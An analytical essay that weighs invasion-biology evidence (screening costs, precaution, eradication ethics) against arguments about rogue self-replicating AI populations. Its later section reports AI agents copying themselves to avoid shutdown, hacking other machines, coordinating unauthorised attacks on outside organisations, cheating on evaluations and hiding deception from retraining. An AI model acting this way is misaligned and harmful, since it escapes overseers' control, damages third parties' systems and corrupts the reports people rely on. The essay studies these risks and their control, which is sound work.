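That simple check may work fairly well, at least for fish. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, describe an unpublished test by Reuben Keller on 154 freshwater fish species introduced to the continental United States. Using only climate and whether the fish had established itself elsewhere, the check would have flagged 74% of the species that went on to have major impacts, 62% of those with minor impacts, 22% of those that established themselves without any impact, and 16% of those that failed to establish. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has a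 similar method that takes a few hours per species. The weakness of this approach is that the first place a species harms has no earlier case to learn from. In the 1940s, for example, the brown tree snake had no record of wiping out an island's birds.

### Are the losses large enough?

A screen's usefulness depends on the ratio of $L$ to $B$, which economists have tried to estimate. Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*, put the average benefit of allowing trade in a new plant species at $281,000 to $410,000 and the damage from an invasive one at $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Subtracting the trade benefit from the damage gives an $L$ about 22 times $B$. At that ratio, refusing a plant has the higher expected value if its chance of becoming invasive is more than about 4%.

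With these values, the screen in the example is well worth using, and so is the Australian system, though by a smaller margin. Refusing all 1,000 species is not, because that would require a ratio of 49. The American figures therefore support screening but not a general ban if only 2% of proposed imports are harmful. If more than about 4% were harmful, even a general ban would be better than admitting everything.

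Screening would be less worthwhile if the base rate were lower. If only 10 of the 1,000 species were harmful, the Australian system would catch 9 of them and fail to accept 297 harmless ones. Refusing all 306 would pay only if $L$ were more than 33 times $B$, so on Springborn's figures the system would lose money. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune's warning therefore matters in practice, because nobody knows whether the true share of harmful imports is 1%, 2% or 5%.

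Springborn and colleagues also built a screen from data on 4,953 plant species. It correctly flags 59% of weeds and wrongly flags 23% of other plants, which is worse than the Australian system's record on major invaders. They still estimate a net benefit of $100,000 to $140,000 per species. That estimate is consistent with their other figures if about 4% of proposed imports are weeds. At that rate, only about one in ten rejected species would be a weed. For reptiles and amphibians, UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports a similar estimate of $54,000 to $141,000 per species.

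Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, tested the worry that Australia's screening excludes too many useful plants. They projected costs and benefits over periods from 10 to 500 years, because a country that admits an invader usually has to live with it. Screening came out ahead across the range of assumptions they thought reasonable, even though they chose low estimates of damage and high estimates of what ornamental plants are worth. (University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* mentions that the system is nearly 90% accurate, but that figure alone wouldn't show that it pays.)

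Lodge and colleagues give two reasons why screening tends to pay despite its many false alarms. First, $B$ is small, because a gardener who can't buy one new shrub will usually spend the money on another. Second, they think the damage from an average invader is very large compared with the trade in an average plant or animal.

The estimate of $L$ is the weakest part of the calculation. If Springborn's damage figures were five times too high, $L$ would be only about 3.5 times $B$, and even the better screen in the example would not pay, so critics who distrust the published costs of invasions have reason to worry. But Haubrock and colleagues point out that some losses, such as those of native biodiversity or people's attachment to a landscape, are difficult or impossible to price, so a dollar figure can be too low. An average $L$ also depends heavily on a few disasters, and including or omitting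 one of them could change the estimate greatly.

A government that screens imports implicitly assumes a value for $L$, even if it has never estimated one. An official who refuses plants with a 5% chance of becoming weeds is acting as though a weed costs at least 19 times what a harmless plant is worth. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (2006) finds that the Australian system's decisions are consistent with a high expected cost of letting in a weed by mistake. It would be more useful for critics and defenders to argue about whether that cost is realistic than about whether introduced species are harmful or harmless.

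### Who has to provide the evidence?

Officials also need a rule for species that nobody has assessed. In *Risk Assessments, Blacklists, and White Lists for Introduced Species*, Simberloff (2006) objects that the United States lets people import any species that is not on a blacklist. Half of the country's invasive introduced species were brought in deliberately, and most of those were not on the blacklist. Simberloff wants a white list as well, so that people could deliberately introduce only species that experts had approved.

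Guiaşu and Tindale objected to an earlier proposal of this kind that no species can be proved safe. That is a good objection to a white list that demands proof of safety, but the decision rule doesn't demand it. On Springborn's figures, experts could approve any plant with less than about a 4% chance of becoming invasive. A refusal can also be temporary, in which case importers lose the few hours or even months an assessment takes, not the whole value of the plant.

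Precaution is much easier to justify for species that travel by accident. Lodge and colleagues observe that nobody expects any benefit from the mussels in a ship's ballast water or the beetles in a wooden crate, so officials can try to exclude them all without knowing which species they are. The relevant cost is that of treating the water or wood, and a single treatment works against many species at once, so it can be worthwhile even if each is very unlikely to do harm. Critics such as Davis need not object, since they also want to keep potentially harmful species out.

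### Refusing, watching and eradicating

People often discuss precaution as if it were one policy, but keeping a species out is very different from trying to remove one that arrived a century ago. Lodge and colleagues write the chance of harm as a product of the chances of passing each stage:

$$P_{\text{harm}} = P_{\text{introduction}} \times P_{\text{establishment}} \times P_{\text{spread}} \times P_{\text{impact}}$$

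Suppose the four probabilities for an ornamental shrub are 50%, 20%, 50% and 40%. Before anyone imports it, the chance that it will do harm is 2%. Once it has established itself in the wild, the chance is 20%, and once it is spreading, 40%. The case for acting gets stronger at each stage, even if nobody has learned more about how the shrub affects other species. But acting also becomes more expensive and less likely to work.

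Refusing entry is usually easier to reverse than granting it, because a country can admit a refused plant later but may never get rid of a harmful one it has let in. This is a reason to refuse somewhat more often than the simple rule suggests, provided that officials review the species they have refused.

Once a small population has appeared, managers can remove it or watch it. Watching, which the signatories of *Non-natives* recommended, is cheaper and avoids destroying something harmless, but it works only if people notice trouble in time. For example, suppose it would cost $200,000 to remove a new population now. If nobody does, there is a 10% chance that it will spread and do $5 million of damage. Watching it costs $50,000 in total, and removing it when it starts to spread would cost $500,000. If the observers are certain to notice in time, the expected cost of watching is

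$$50{,}000 + 0.10 \times 500{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

which is half the cost of removing it now. If they have only a 50% chance of noticing in time, the expected cost rises to $325,000, and immediate removal is the better choice. Watching is cheaper only if they have at least a 78% chance.

The delays that defenders worry about can therefore support either policy. A shrub that stays in a few gardens for 50 years gives managers plenty of time to notice it. *Weed risk assessment* recommends early detection because weeds are quick to survey and often take a long time to spread. But a plant that slowly changes the soil may do its damage while observers are still watching for it to spread. An agency may also stop paying observers after ten uneventful years.

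Whether to act early also depends on how fast the invader spreads. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, describe two opposing incentives, to act before the invader spreads and to wait before spending money that can't be recovered. They find that waiting makes more sense for species that spread slowly and predictably, and immediate action for those that spread fast.

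The best policy for a single species can differ from place to place. Miconia is an introduced tree that threatens forests and water supplies in Hawaii. *Control of Invasive Species* concludes that managers should reduce its population now on Oahu, Maui and the island of Hawaii, but should put off control spending on Kauai.

Precaution is hardest to justify against an old, widespread population. Removing it is expensive, and native animals may have come to rely on it. People have also had decades to see what it does. If researchers have looked carefully and found no damage, harm is less likely than it was on arrival, though Brazilian pepper shows that it is still possible. If the species is doing obvious damage, managers don't need a precautionary argument to act, but they do need to know whether removal would work and what it would cost.

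### The animals that die

Acting before harm is shown can itself harm animals. Arian Wallach, who co-wrote the 2024 critique of bias with Pereyra and colleagues, is among the conservationists who consider killing introduced animals a serious moral harm, even when it helps native species. According to Simberloff and colleagues, the critique describes people who eradicate sentient invaders as callous and cruel.

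Simberloff and colleagues reply that this ignores the reasons for eradications, which can include protecting individual animals as well as native populations. An introduced predator also kills animals, so leaving it alone leads to deaths too. They accept that some eradications have had bad results, but say that many more have greatly helped conservation and prevented extinctions.

This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the animals that people kill, but it doesn't show that eradication always saves lives. If 500 rats on an island eat 2,000 seabird chicks a year, poisoning the rats saves fewer than 2,000 chicks a year, because many of them would have starved or died in storms anyway. The poison may also kill other animals, and some deaths are more painful than others.

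Counting can't settle the whole dispute either. Some people think it is worse to poison a rat than to let the rat kill a chick. A defender of poisoning can answer that people brought the rats, so people are partly responsible for the chicks' deaths. That is true, but people may owe the rats something for the same reason, since the rats didn't choose to come. People also disagree about whether the last 100 birds of a species matter more than 100 birds of a common one. Conservationists generally think they do, while someone who cares only about the suffering of individual animals may not.

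The objection is especially strong when nobody has shown that the introduced animals do any harm, because eradication is certain to kill animals and may not prevent any deaths. Suppose killing 1,000 introduced animals would remove a 2% risk of their eventually killing 20,000 native ones. On average, this would save 400 animals and kill 1,000. If the risk were 20%, it would save 4,000. Someone who would ban a plant because of a 2% risk could therefore consistently refuse to kill animals to remove the same risk.

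But waiting for better evidence can increase the number of animals killed. If 10 animals escape and their number doubles every year, there will be 320 after five years. If managers then find that the animals are harmful, they will have to kill 32 times as many as at the start. If the population has become too large to eradicate, they may have to kill some every year to keep it down. Refusing to import the animals avoids the choice between killing them early and waiting for evidence, so people who object to the killing have their own reason to support strict border controls.

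## What does the dispute imply for alarm about rogue AI populations?

A rogue AI population is a hypothetical set of AI systems that copy themselves and keep running outside human control. Invasive species are an obvious comparison, since they also multiply where people don't want them and are hard to remove. If invasion biologists have exaggerated the harm that introduced species do, people who worry about rogue AI have made the same mistake only where their claims rest on invasion biology, and fewer of their claims do than one might expect.

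### Who makes the comparison?

The most explicit comparison between AI and invasive species is in a TechRadar headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. The article is about *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by two biologists and an AI researcher. They warn that AI systems may soon evolve in the Darwinian sense, with copies that vary, pass on their differences and compete.

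The phrase "invasive species" seems to come from the press. TechRadar puts it in quotation marks in the headline but never uses it in the article. Supercar Blondie's *Scientists warn AI could become capable of Darwinian evolution* attributes the comparison to the researchers. But the comparison does not appear in the long passages from the paper that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* or in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

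Müller and colleagues themselves prefer to compare evolving AI to bacteria. Widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant strains, and they argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will likewise favour the systems best at getting around it. This argument doesn't depend on the bacteria coming from somewhere else. Critics of invasion biology dispute neither natural selection nor antibiotic resistance, so their work gives no reason to doubt it. But the argument applies only if some of the population survives, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. On Anacapa Island the poison killed every rat, so no resistant rats were left to breed.

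Boudry prefers a comparison with domestic animals. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that people breed AI systems to be obedient, much as they bred dogs, and that the grave danger would come if very capable systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* also warns that evolving AI could escape and run feral. The feral comparison brings the AI debate closest to invasion biology, because feral cats, goats and pigs have done much of the damage on islands.

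*The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum essay, predicts a "self-replicating ecology of digital life" in which AI systems compete for computers and experiment on their own descendants. Its author infers this mainly from recent AI incidents. The essay takes its name and the idea of selection pressure from ecology, but no data.

Other warnings do not draw on ecology. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists several threat models that AI developers and evaluators use, including one on autonomous replication from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The main abilities in these models are acquiring resources, self-replicating and self-improving. These models would be no weaker even if the critics of invasion biology were right about everything.

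### Borrowing equations instead of cases

Some researchers take mathematical models from ecology and leave its case histories alone. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a group of agents that break into computers and start more agents would keep growing. For agents that work together, their equation is

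$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of active AI systems and $\tau$ is the average length of an attempt to add more. The chance that $N$ systems succeed together is $p(N)$, and a success adds $\kappa$ new systems for each existing one. During time $\tau$, the population also loses a share $\mu$ of its members, for instance because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out. The population grows if $p(N) > \mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if $p(N) < \mu/\kappa$.

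Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.1, so the group needs a success rate above 20% to grow. If ten agents succeed 5% of the time, they lose an average of 0.75 members per attempt and die out. If a thousand of the same agents succeed 30% of the time, they gain an average of 50 members per attempt. The larger group has passed a threshold size, although its individual agents are no more capable. Without collaboration there is no such threshold, because attempts and losses both increase in proportion to the group's size.

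Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. For AI, the effect means that a test of ten agents may show nothing wrong even if a thousand would be dangerous. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and to measure how the group's hacking ability grows.

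They describe the model as a toy and state its assumptions. One is that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows. But if a thousand agents are easier to notice than ten, and defenders remove 20% of them per attempt instead of 10%, the large group in the example loses 50 members instead of gaining 50. Another assumption is that the agents never run out of computers to break into.

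The model also predicts growth rather than harm. The introduced species that spread fastest aren't reliably the ones that do the most damage. An AI population that grows by breaking into other people's computers does some harm by growing, but the equation doesn't predict whether the result would be a large cloud computing bill or something much worse.

Doubts about the harm from introduced species matter little when researchers borrow an equation from ecology, because they can measure its terms in AI systems and change the equation if it fits badly. The doubts matter more for comparisons that rely on what invasive species have done.

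### Is there a base rate to borrow?

Roughly nine in ten established introduced species have no documented harm. That figure can't be used to estimate how many rogue AI populations would be harmless, because it describes plants, insects and other organisms that people happened to move around the world. The higher estimates of harm from invasion biology's defenders can't be applied to AI either, for the same reason. Ecologists disagree about the share of harmful species even among introduced species, for which they have thousands of cases.

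Anyone estimating a base rate for AI would also have to decide what to count. Suppose AI systems make 10,000 attempts to copy themselves outside human control. In 100 attempts the copies last at least a day, in 10 of those they last at least a month, and in one of those 10 they do serious damage. The rate of serious damage is then 0.01% of attempts, 1% of populations that last a day, or 10% of those that last a month. Two people could therefore quote rates of 0.01% and 10% while holding the same beliefs about AI.

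If Boudry is right that AI has been under "total domestication" for its whole history, there are no feral AIs to count yet. He suggests computer viruses as the closest analogue. He points out that hackers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

To see how much this could show, suppose that 1,000 computer viruses had spread widely and none had been catastrophic. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.3% per virus, a record that clean would have a probability of only

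$$0.997^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

We could therefore be fairly confident that the chance is below 0.3%. The same limit would apply to rogue AI populations only if they were about as dangerous as ordinary viruses, which is disputed. *The Next Ecology* argues that AI replicators would be very different from past viruses because they could adapt faster than a human programmer. Even a limit of 0.3% would not be very reassuring if there were many populations. With 300 independent ones at that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 59%.

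### What counts as "rogue"?

The word "rogue", like "invasive", can have harm built into its definition. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The claim that potentially rogue AIs could be catastrophic is therefore true by definition.

Bengio argues, independently of his definition of rogue AI, that people could build such a system, and that a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals would qualify unless those goals included human well-being. He also considers the objection that harm may not follow just because it could. The reasoning becomes circular when someone reads that an AI system has "gone rogue" in the sense of copying itself without permission, and then applies a conclusion about rogue AIs in Bengio's sense.

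An AI system might copy itself to a rented server, answer customers' emails for a fee and use the money to pay for the server. It would be rogue in the sense that it is outside human control, but whether it could do catastrophic harm would depend on what else it can do and how it behaves. One could reasonably argue that the loss of control is itself bad, because nobody could correct the system if it later started doing something worse. But that argument is about risk, and someone has to make it instead of relying on the word "rogue".

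*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) avoids the problem by defining self-replication as a system deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. It discusses possible harms, such as disruption to other services, separately. Some invasion biologists similarly propose recording spread and impact separately.

### Famous disasters and famous truces

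Anyone who wants to make rogue AI sound dangerous can mention the brown tree snake. Its introduction is famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how often introductions go badly. It does show that a single introduced species can wipe out most of an island's forest birds while biologists are still looking for another cause. Although this isn't evidence about computers, it is relevant to someone who thinks a disaster of this kind couldn't happen or that experts would notice in time.

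Reassuring comparisons can be just as selective. Boudry thinks that even feral AI would be unlikely to end the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. This is true mainly of species that have lived together for a long time. A parasite that can live in only one host species dies out if it kills off that species, so the pairs we see today are the ones that lasted.

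The rule fails most often with introduced species, such as avian malaria in Hawaii and the rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands. Boudry's examples are apt if rogue AI is like a parasite in its usual host, but not if it is more like a predator that has just arrived on an island. We can't determine from ecology which it resembles.

Boudry himself mentions one exception, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction. He replies that those animals were slow-witted compared with humans, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with benign, domesticated AIs. He expects people to use the domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones.

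Biological control applies the same idea to living things. It went badly wrong with the rosy wolfsnail and the tamarisk beetles but not, as far as anyone knows, with the purple loosestrife beetles. These cases can support either conclusion about defensive AI, which is a good reason to test the defensive AI instead of relying on the analogy.

The critics of invasion biology also offer little help to someone who thinks AI alarm is overblown. Davis and colleagues accepted that some invasions had been disastrous and still wanted governments to keep potentially harmful species out. A warning that one rogue AI population in a hundred might be disastrous is the kind of claim they accept about introduced species. The critics' work is a problem only for the argument that rogue AI populations would usually be disastrous because invasive species usually are.

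### Does it matter where an AI system came from?

Defenders of invasion biology can cite comparisons of introduced and native species, such as the American plant counts, to show that origin predicts harm. No such comparison shows that a system is more dangerous because it is artificial. To test this, researchers could, for instance, give AI agents and human contractors the same access to a company's computers and record how often each group misused it.

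The defenders explain the pattern in nature by native species' lack of experience with the newcomers, but that explanation wouldn't automatically apply to rogue AI either. People and security systems might be just as unprepared, but they can prepare for something they have never met. Researchers would have to test the defences to find out how unprepared they are.

Boudry also argues from AI's origins, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Companies, regulators and customers have all favoured obedient, helpful systems, so he sees no reason to expect selfish ones unless a long period of blind selection produces them. A commenter on his essay adds that AI could only be feral, not wild. Feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so AI bred for docility might stay fairly docile after it escaped.

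The record of introduced species gives this argument only limited support. The feral cats, goats and pigs that have damaged islands all have domesticated ancestors. Domestication made these animals easier for people to live with, but a goat tame enough to milk can still eat the last specimens of a rare plant. These are famous cases too, so they show only that domestic origin doesn't guarantee that a species will be harmless.

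A species' origin is most useful when we know nothing else about the species, and the same should be true of an AI system's origin. Developers can observe how a system behaves before they release it, so they should usually give its behavior more weight than the fact that it is artificial or was trained to be polite.

However, Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who try 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters, but users who then give it ten million tasks should expect about 100.

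Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genes. That is true, but the comparison is reassuring only if a bad AI system can do no more damage than a bad dog.

Two of Boudry's points about deception are also in tension. In one essay he says that AI companies retrain systems that deceive people, so deception makes a system less likely to survive into the next version. In the other he says that a system's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. But if companies remove the deception they notice, a system's future depends partly on whether they notice it. Retraining could then reduce deception overall but increase the share that companies can't detect, which is close to what Müller and colleagues fear.

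### What tests and incidents can show

Direct evidence about AI has grown quickly. The 2025 paper on self-replication reports that AI systems copied themselves without human help and could do so to avoid being shut down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that AI agents could also break into other computers and copy themselves there. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the danger is close.

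Their earlier paper was more cautious, saying that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The two statements may be consistent if "full" replication means more than the tests required, such as copies that can maintain themselves indefinitely. But one of the tests came out between the paper and the reply, so any assessment of what AI can't do may soon be out of date.

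Some evidence comes from incidents outside planned replication tests. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up a message board inside the company's own systems, where they shared security flaws and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Crawley and Tanaka treat this partly as a case of recruitment, since some agents drew in others that were already running. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate in an attack nobody authorised, which studies of snakes or mussels could not have shown.

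METR has also studied whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, often in elaborate ways. It offers the explanation that training rewards systems for convincing people that they have solved a problem. This is evidence about the agents' conduct, and it suggests a cause that developers could try to change.

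These results show what AI systems can do in a test, but not how often they do it in ordinary use, just as a species' worst recorded effect doesn't describe its typical behaviour. A system that can copy itself may not try to, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that current systems may lack lasting motives to replicate. Researchers also choose test conditions that are likely to reveal a problem. For example, one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has an automated process that keeps shutting services down, to see whether agents copy themselves under pressure.

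Boudry is also more generally sceptical of tests that seem to reveal bad motives. He argues that language models continue the story they are given, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will say what a rogue AI would say. This is a fair objection to concluding from a model's words that it wants to survive. It is weaker against the Hugging Face attack, because outside organisations had real intruders in their systems, whatever the agents wanted. Boudry himself points out that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone.

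The bigger gap in the evidence concerns what happens after a system has copied itself. A rogue AI population would have to pass through roughly the same stages as an introduced species, and the tests mainly cover the first. Suppose a new test raises the estimated chance that a system could copy itself outside its developer's control from 10% to 80%, but the copies would still have only a 1% chance of lasting. The chance of a lasting population rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. The test result is important, but whether copies would last now deserves more study than whether a system can copy itself.

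*The Next Ecology* gives one reason that chance may be low for the strongest systems. Running a copy of a leading model takes something like a million dollars' worth of hardware, which is hard to steal or rent unnoticed. Its author expects the cost to fall and suspects AI models will be replicating themselves by the end of 2027. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once a population has spread over many machines there is "no single off switch". The lack of an off switch makes removal difficult, but it doesn't show how long a population would survive if defenders kept finding and removing its members.

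### The "Wuhan moment"

Alarming language adds no more evidence about AI than it does about tamarisk. Müller and colleagues asked whether we are approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled the evolution of AI. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that experts knew how such a virus could emerge and that stricter rules could have limited the danger. Boudry then doubted that experts had known all the ways one could emerge, or that rules could have done more than lower the risk. By then the argument was about virology and added no evidence about AI.

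In the AI debate, as in invasion biology, it is easy to dismiss people by explaining why they believe something. Boudry suspects that AI experts project the drives of evolved creatures onto machines, much as Subramaniam suspected that anxiety about immigration fed the panic about foreign plants. Both suspicions may be right, but rogue AI could be dangerous even if everyone who feared it started from a mistaken idea of machine minds. Boudry also argues directly that current systems have no lasting interests of their own, and people can assess that argument without knowing why anyone fears AI.

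Calling the sceptics denialists would not be useful either. Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI in the wild would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate. He disputes how close we are to that point and whether it would mean the end of the world, and neither question has an agreed answer for him to deny.

### Acting before there is a rogue population

The critics' objections weaken the precautionary argument least, because it holds even if most cases are harmless. Applying it to AI still requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what prevention would cost.

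Müller and colleagues begin their reply with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They then argue that, because some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This rule is stronger than the one they quote, because the declaration covers only cost-effective measures, and knowing the worst outcome isn't enough to tell whether a measure is cost-effective.

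Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. When several countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, he says, they took away a product that prevented more clots than it caused. He nevertheless accepts something like Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", which allows for special caution when a new technology's risks are terrible and irreversible. He also supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

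They can agree on the ban despite disagreeing about the danger because the ban is cheap. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (an invented figure). A ban on releasing self-replicating agents that costs $1 billion in lost benefits is worthwhile if

$$\text{reduction in probability} > \frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$10\text{ trillion}} = 0.01\%$$

If a halt to all work on AI agents cost $1 trillion, it would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance should therefore oppose the halt, but support the ban if it would prevent even a fiftieth of that risk. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% might support both.

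Expensive measures to reduce the risk of societal collapse can affect other catastrophic risks, so even if no sum of money represents such a collapse, it doesn't follow that any reduction in the risk is worth any price. If Boudry is right that people will need well-behaved AI to find and remove the feral kind, halting work on AI agents in some countries could leave those countries less able to deal with a population that started elsewhere. An assessment of preventive measures has to include effects like this, even if nobody can put a monetary value on them.

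Most of the measures that Müller and colleagues propose fall between a ban on release and a general halt. According to The Brighter Side of News, they include human approval before a system can deploy or host itself, staged releases, audits and routine tests for deception. Their cost depends on the details. Requiring a person to approve every new copy of an agent could be expensive for a company that runs thousands of them, but requiring approval only when an agent tries to run on a machine its owner doesn't control would cost much less.

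Regulators would also need to know which systems to apply the measures to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use until someone defines it in measurable terms. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole system around a model instead of the model alone.

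This would be a screen, like the questionnaire that Australian officials use for new plants, and it would make the same two kinds of error. Researchers could check the Australian questionnaire against hundreds of plants that had already become weeds or failed to, but there are no known cases to check an AI screen against, so its first thresholds would be partly guesswork. Crawley and Tanaka expect their threshold to fall as models improve, and want developers to re-estimate it for each new generation.
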